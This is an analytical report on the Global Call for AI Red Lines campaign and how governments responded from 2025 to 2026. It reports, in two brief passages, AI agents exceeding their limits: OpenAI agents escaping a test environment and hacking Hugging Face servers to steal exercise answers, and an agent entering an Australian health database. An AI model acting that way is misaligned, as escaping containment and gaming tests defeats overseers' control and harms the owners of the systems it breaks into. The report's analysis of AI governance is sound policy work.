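Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, announced the call at the UN on the morning of 22 September 2025. She urged governments to "define what AI should never be allowed to do". According to UN India's programme, she spoke at a meeting to mark the UN's 80th anniversary, as one of three eminent guests invited to reflect on the organisation's role. Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* describes this as an opening address to the General Assembly, which slightly overstates the occasion. The general debate, in which governments set out their positions, began the next day. The General Assembly didn't vote on the call, which the organisers describe as a civil society initiative.

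At a briefing for reporters that day, Segerie said that if countries couldn't yet agree on what they wanted to do with AI, they had to "at least agree on what AI must never do".

Two days later the Security Council held an open debate on AI and international security (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Bengio briefed the Council and mentioned the call and its 200 supporters. The Council was probably the most important audience the campaign reached that week, although the American delegate rejected global governance of AI in the same debate.

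On 25 September, Segerie and Iliadis discussed red lines with the physicist Anthony Aguirre at AI Safety Connect, an event at UN headquarters. Iliadis raised the common fear that red lines would "stop innovation". Aguirre replied that unregulated development isn't the same as progress, and pointed to the diplomacy that had prevented the worst outcomes of nuclear technology. That is a fair general answer, but the effect on innovation depends on which red lines governments choose. A ban on AI control of nuclear launches would barely affect the industry, while the standard of proof that Segerie and Russell propose could rule out most of its current products. Two of the three speakers were the campaign's lead organisers, and someone from a company that stood to lose from that standard might have pressed the point.

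CeSIA counted 300 media mentions of the call, including in *Le Monde*, *The New York Times* and on the BBC. AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) gave the number of signatories, named the AI companies where some of them worked, listed several of the examples and quoted the text at some length. Some outlets exaggerated the signatories' standing. Semafor's headline, *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025), suggested that sitting presidents had signed, but the heads of state and ministers counted in the press release had all left office.

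### Who signed

The campaign's own counts were as follows:

| | 22 September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent people | 200+ | 300+ |
| Organisations | 70+ | 90+ |
| Former heads of state or ministers | 9 | 11 |
| Prize winners | 10 Nobel laureates | 15 Nobel and Turing recipients |

CeSIA has elsewhere described the people in the third row simply as heads of state, which is an overstatement. The site identifies only Mary Robinson of Ireland, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Francisco Sagasti of Peru as former presidents. Enrico Letta was prime minister of Italy, and others were ministers, such as Yanis Varoufakis in Greece and Brice Lalonde in France.

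The fifteen in the last row includes Turing Award winners, so the row doesn't show growth from ten. The site lists nine people who won a Nobel Prize in their own right and three more who won the Turing Award. The total reaches fifteen only if it also includes three people who received or shared in a peace prize through an organisation, one through the chemical weapons watchdog and two through the UN's climate panel.

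These exaggerations are small, and the list is impressive without them. It includes Hinton, Bengio, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, and the chemist Jennifer Doudna. Several prominent Chinese scientists and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also signed, so the call is not a purely Western project. Staff of leading AI companies signed as individuals, among them the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. By July 2026 the organisations on the list included the Chinese developer Z.ai, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

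### Extinction, superintelligence and the missing lines

Some people in the AI safety community were disappointed that the call didn't mention extinction. A one-sentence statement in 2023 had called mitigating the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. Segerie replied that the organisers had hesitated a lot over the word but left it out because it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. The call refers instead to the loss of meaningful human control, which Segerie considers the precursor to most of the worst scenarios, including extinction. Early signatories had also told the organisers that policymakers would find this wording more concrete.

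Outsiders can't check who would have refused, but one signatory's reservations make the claim plausible. In *AI red lines*, Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote that he couldn't fully endorse the word "soon" in the call's statement that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities. He also disagreed with its description of what current models are doing. He signed anyway because he thought too little had been done about the risks. Since he had reservations about even the milder text, a sentence on extinction might well have kept him and others like him from signing.

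The call doesn't name superintelligence either. One reader argued that superintelligence should be the most important red line, because bans on particular weapons or on self-replication might not restrain systems that surpass humans as far as humans surpass animals. Segerie answered that the campaign wanted to cover the precursors, so its examples include a red line on self-improvement.

The reader then asked how that line would work in practice. AI companies already use AI to write code and help train new models. If the line covers only *fully* autonomous improvement, a company could comply by having an employee approve whatever the system proposed, which might hardly slow the improvement. The reader suggested limiting capability directly, for example by testing how well AI agents can run a small business or manage a software project over a long period. The campaign's wording still allows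 this workaround, because an employee's approval would count as "explicit human authorisation".

Outside the AI safety community, the main criticism was that the call committed nobody to anything. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* made this point in its title. The article observed that the call's only concrete proposal was a structure for a future agreement: a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body to oversee both. The hard part, settling the details, would be left to governments with competing motives. PBS quoted a researcher at Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, who expected the UN's new AI mechanisms to be "mostly powerless". The organisers' plan relies on two of them, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue between governments.

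The organisers reply that red lines are the minimum on which rival states can agree, and that those states have to draw the lines themselves. A supporter in the online discussion thought this would appeal to governments because it respects their autonomy. Leaving the lines to states also made the call easier to sign, since a human rights campaigner and an OpenAI co-founder could both support it without agreeing on any prohibition.

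The same openness makes it easy for a government to welcome the call and do nothing. The organisers could have picked one red line first, such as a binding version of what the United States and China had already said about nuclear weapons. The campaign would have been narrower and might have drawn fewer signatories, but governments would have had to answer yes or no.

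## What governments did about red lines, October 2025 to December 2026

By December 2025 CeSIA had hundreds of supporters for the Global Call but no government willing to lead on it. Its funding proposal from that month described how it hoped to find one and get a UN resolution within nine months.

### The plan and the money

CeSIA planned to work on companies and governments at the same time. It would bring together the safety teams of the leading AI companies to agree on common risk thresholds, then ask regulators to adopt them. It had tried the format at a pilot workshop in October 2024, where by its own account the participants agreed that thresholds should be harmonised, which was easy to accept because nobody had to change a threshold.

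CeSIA needed a "champion state" to sponsor a resolution at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Its first choice was France, which has a permanent seat on the Security Council and would preside over the G7 that year. Its 2026 calendar began in January with visits to diplomatic missions in New York and Geneva and a workshop for AI companies at a conference in Singapore. It continued with the AI summit in Delhi in February, the G7 summit in June and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI in July. If no state came forward, CeSIA would concentrate on the companies. If the great powers blocked an agreement, it would settle for a coalition of willing countries.

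CeSIA asked for $150,000 immediately to cover the first half of 2026 and estimated that it needed about $400,000 for the full year. Nine days before the appeal closed, it had raised nothing. The money may have come from elsewhere. On 9 December, Longview Philanthropy had recommended CeSIA for $2 million over two years, though CeSIA stressed that this was only a recommendation and that it had not yet received anything. CeSIA was hiring by spring, according to its *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*. The hiring suggests that some funding had arrived but doesn't show where it came from.

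The proposal quotes Jérôme Barbier, a specialist in UN diplomacy, who gave the plan "a significant chance of success" if it had enough resources. It also lists Barbier as one of CeSIA's advisers. CeSIA said that other organisations active at the UN had told it they would not work on red lines, and argued that this was a reason to fund CeSIA, since nobody else would do the job. But their refusal could equally mean that people who knew the UN well thought the idea had little chance.

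CeSIA defined seven levels of success in advance, from learning something useful and sharing it to a UN resolution that opens negotiations by the end of 2026. It argued that even the third or fourth level, an accepted norm or better technical definitions, would have substantial value.

### Delhi, Evian and Geneva

The India summit in February 2026 drew official delegations from more than 80 countries and ended with a declaration organised around seven "chakras", such as safe and trustworthy AI. In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"), CeSIA complained that all seven rested on voluntary measures without legal force, and counted the word "voluntary" fifteen times. CeSIA also co-hosted a workshop alongside the summit on defining and governing unacceptable AI risks, but its newsletter gives only the topic.

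CeSIA took more encouragement from the heads of the leading AI companies, and concluded that industry and scientists agreed that a binding global framework was needed. Of the three it quoted, only Dario Amodei of Anthropic had gone that far. He thought a global treaty with verification, signed by China, was possible. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the world "may need something like an IAEA" for coordination, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted minimum shared standards, which could be voluntary. The same newsletter reported that Anthropic, under competitive pressure, had dropped its promise never to train or deploy a new model without sufficient safety measures. That reversal is a good argument for common rules, and also a reason not to treat a chief executive's remarks as a commitment.

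The campaign's best chance came from France's G7 presidency, which announced that it wanted to build an international consensus on AI safety. CeSIA called the ministerial meeting in Paris on 29 May a window of opportunity. That month, CeSIA and the Paris Peace Forum, which runs an annual conference on global governance, also consulted researchers on AI safety and cybersecurity (Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research*).

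CeSIA wanted the G7 to commit, at the leaders' summit at Evian in June, to building the capacity for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. The G7 would use this capacity after an extreme "warning shot" (a serious incident that falls short of catastrophe) or once an AI system had crossed a red line. The request was clever because governments would only have to prepare for a slowdown, not start one.

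There is little sign that CeSIA got this statement. Its July newsletter doesn't mention one, though it would have been the campaign's greatest success. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which governments and companies signed in November, lists "the G7 Evian AI meeting" among the efforts it builds on, but attributes no particular commitment to that meeting.

In July 2026, during internal tests, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to their exercises. The incident was close to a warning shot, but a G7 pledge might have made no difference. CeSIA's wording left open whether such an incident was extreme enough, so somebody would first have had to decide.

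Also in July, governments met in Geneva for the Global Dialogue. CeSIA had hoped to put red lines on the agenda or organise a public consultation about them. In the end it published an analysis of the 1,534 submissions that governments, companies, universities and civil society organisations had sent to the Dialogue. CeSIA reported that 73% of them cited safety, nine in ten proposed at least one governance measure, and binding instruments were more popular than voluntary ones, even among companies.

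The last finding is surprising and would matter a great deal if it held up, but the newsletter doesn't explain how CeSIA sorted the submissions, what counted as citing safety, or how many came from companies. It gives no figure for red lines. A submission that mentions child safety once and a detailed proposal for a treaty might both count towards the 73%. People who write to a UN consultation on governing AI also tend to want AI governed, and a count of documents gives a small charity the same weight as a large country. CeSIA did put every submission online with the quotes behind its figures, so a sceptic could recode a sample by hand and compare. The count is evidence of what contributors wanted, but it doesn't show what governments agreed to in Geneva.

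CeSIA's most concrete work that month was on a model treaty on advanced AI, published by the Future of Life Institute. More than 25 specialists in international governance helped develop it. CeSIA contributed to the red lines, which include bans on autonomous cyberweapons, on helping anyone develop weapons of mass destruction, and on circumventing human control. Readers can assemble their own version of the treaty on a website and download it. The treaty fills a gap in the Global Call, which had left others to define the prohibitions and the mechanisms for applying them, but no government has put it forward.

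### September 2026 at the UN

On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for red lines on AI. Two weeks later a group of national leaders published a text on the same dangers, but it did not use the phrase "red lines".

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) came from the leaders of Norway and Finland. The first signatories were the President of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when an AI system crosses a capability threshold.

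The institution resembles the watchdog that the Global Call's organisers want. The thresholds are weaker than red lines would be, because crossing one leads only to a meeting. The leaders committed only to exploring the idea.

The September text did not use the words "red lines", but it was still a real advance because the people backing it were in office. The heads of state and government ministers on the Global Call's own list had all left office. The original list did not include France, Britain, the United States or China.

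AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches during that month's high-level week of the General Assembly, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

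A year earlier, after the debate of September 2025, Segerie had written online that almost all members of the Council favoured AI regulation "or" red lines. That wording would include governments that favour regulation, as nearly all do in some form, but accept no absolute prohibitions. The best example in the post was a red line, Secretary-General António Guterres's demand for a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control. But Guterres is not a member of the Council, and he had been asking for that ban since well before the Global Call.

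### The United States, China and France

The United States rejected global governance of AI at the Council in September 2025 and held the same position a year later. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated at the Delhi summit that the administration "totally" rejected it. In September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation, he said at the Council that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance".

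Its critics attribute this to money and rivalry. In *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), leaders and their aides describe the United States as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that drives its stock market and economic growth. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, summed up President Trump's message as "The only thing that matters is beating China". That is an opponent's paraphrase, but the worry about losing to China is reasonable. The United States has most of the leading developers, so it would bear most of the burden of a treaty, and it would lose its lead if others signed and cheated. Only strong verification, which nobody has built yet, would address that worry.

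The administration rejects control by an international body, but doesn't object to control as such. In July it launched Gold Eagle, a programme to find and fix security flaws in frontier models, which according to CeSIA would let the government decide who gets early access to the most powerful ones. It also made what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. Washington's support for a UN resolution is therefore hard to win, but there is room for agreements between the US and China like their earlier statement on nuclear weapons.

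China took the opposite side at the Council in September 2026. It had already acted on this position in July by founding a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which 29 countries joined, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. CeSIA thought the organization could lead to international standards for AI development. But basing it in Shanghai also gives China influence over those standards, and a government can support global governance without supporting red lines. China was reportedly considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models, similar to those the United States had placed on American ones. China signed neither the leaders' call in September nor the Paris Declaration in November.

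France did more than any other large country to put the subject on the agenda. It used its presidency of the Security Council to convene the September meeting, which its foreign minister chaired. It argued that AI is a matter of international security, and therefore for the Council, because it gives more people access to expertise that could be used in cyber, biological or chemical attacks. France's position had changed considerably since February 2025, when President Macron promised to accelerate.

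France was less strict at home, where it supported the EU's postponement of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, as CeSIA pointed out. The two positions are compatible, because the postponed rules mostly concern ordinary uses of AI such as hiring, while the Council discussed the most capable models. But France has not adopted the campaign's central demand in either place.

### November and December 2026

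On 9 November Macron hosted around 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most by video. The resulting Paris Declaration has more substance than the 2025 summit text. Companies that signed it promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also committed to a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, publishing the non-sensitive results, and sharing information about serious incidents. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers.

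The shutdown promise is close to one of the Global Call's examples, the ban on systems that people cannot switch off. The promise is narrower because a company cannot control copies of a model that others have already downloaded, and it doesn't forbid anyone from building a system that fails the test. The declaration doesn't mention red lines.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA considered the agreement weak, and notes that it contains no shared risk limits. The criticism is fair. CeSIA had wanted common thresholds from the companies above all, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the agreement without settling on one. A common evaluation framework is probably a necessary first step, though, because two companies can't share a limit if they measure different things.

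The Dutch government's copy lists nine governments and nine companies, but Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone appear only on the Dutch list, and the Japanese company Sakana AI appears only in Stanciuc's. Macron wrote that the meeting had obtained commitments "from everyone". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

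Governments came closest to drafting a red line on 21 November, when they agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The decision does not prohibit anything yet. The Global Call includes weapons that kill without meaningful human control among its examples of red lines, but diplomats had been discussing such weapons long before the campaign began.

Two days later, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged countries to create within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with an agreement on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The summit's call to action was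 mostly about investment in AI for poorer countries.

At the Security Council on 24 November, Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports two firmer demands: that humans alone decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and that states urgently begin negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Both would be red lines in the campaign's sense. But the deadline for the wider framework is late 2027, almost a year after the Global Call's, and Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026.

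On 1 December 2026 EU ministers proposed a global agreement to control the development of AI, according to the Belarusian news site Хартия'97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026) ("The EU proposes a global agreement on AI safety"), which cites Politico. This was a month before the campaign's deadline for governments to finish such an agreement.

### CeSIA's seven levels

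The table sets CeSIA's levels against events up to 5 December 2026.

| Level | What CeSIA meant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understanding | Learn from the work and share it | Reached: CeSIA published its analysis of the UN submissions |
| 2. Awareness | Senior politicians know more about AI risks | Reached: 128 speeches at the General Assembly mentioned AI, and the Security Council discussed loss of control |
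| 3. Policy norm | Major forums discuss coordinating thresholds, or AI companies sign a shared statement | Largely reached: the September call refers to capability thresholds, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed in Paris |
| 4. Technical readiness | Better definitions of thresholds, ready for use | Partly reached: the model treaty and the campaign's longer definition of cyberattack exist, but no regulator is known to have adopted them |
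| 5. Company harmonisation | Safety-conscious companies adopt the same thresholds | Not reached: the Paris Declaration contains no shared limits |
| 6. Political agreement | A G7 statement or UN resolution that mentions red lines | No sign of either |
| 7. Hard resolution | A UN resolution that opens negotiations by the end of 2026 | No sign of one, with less than four weeks left |

The first level was almost certain to be reached. The third is the most generous reading in the table, because the September call would have states meet about thresholds without first agreeing what they are. A stricter reader would mark it as half reached. The weapons decision doesn't count towards the seventh level, since it covers a single use of AI and came from a separate process.

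### What the campaign can take credit for

Most of the autumn's events had well-documented causes other than the Global Call. The leaders who signed the September text wrote that they were acting because AI systems had recently broken through safeguards and into real systems, and because scientists and executives were warning about the pace of development. Zeff and colleagues trace the effort to direct contacts between heads of government. Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Carney was discussing AI regulation with Macron around the same time. The EU ministers were responding to new warnings from Amodei.

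The Paris Declaration is a more direct test, because its signatories listed the efforts they were building on: an earlier G7 process, the Seoul commitments, the Evian meeting, the Security Council session and the September call by national leaders. They didn't include the Global Call, although CeSIA is based in Paris and its director had led the campaign.

None of this rules out influence. Diplomats seldom credit campaigners, and a private briefing may leave no public record. CeSIA says it has briefed senior policymakers in France, which later convened the Council, and Bengio had told the Council about the Global Call a year earlier. France also did much of what CeSIA had hoped a champion state would do. But CeSIA picked France because it already held the G7 presidency, had a seat on the Council and took an interest in AI, and France might have acted for the same reasons without any prompting.

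Neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration mentions red lines. This is perhaps the best evidence that the campaign did not shape the governments' texts, since its central term would probably have appeared in at least one of them if it had. The September call took up verification and capability thresholds, and the Paris Declaration took up verification and shutdown, but other people had been proposing all of these for years.
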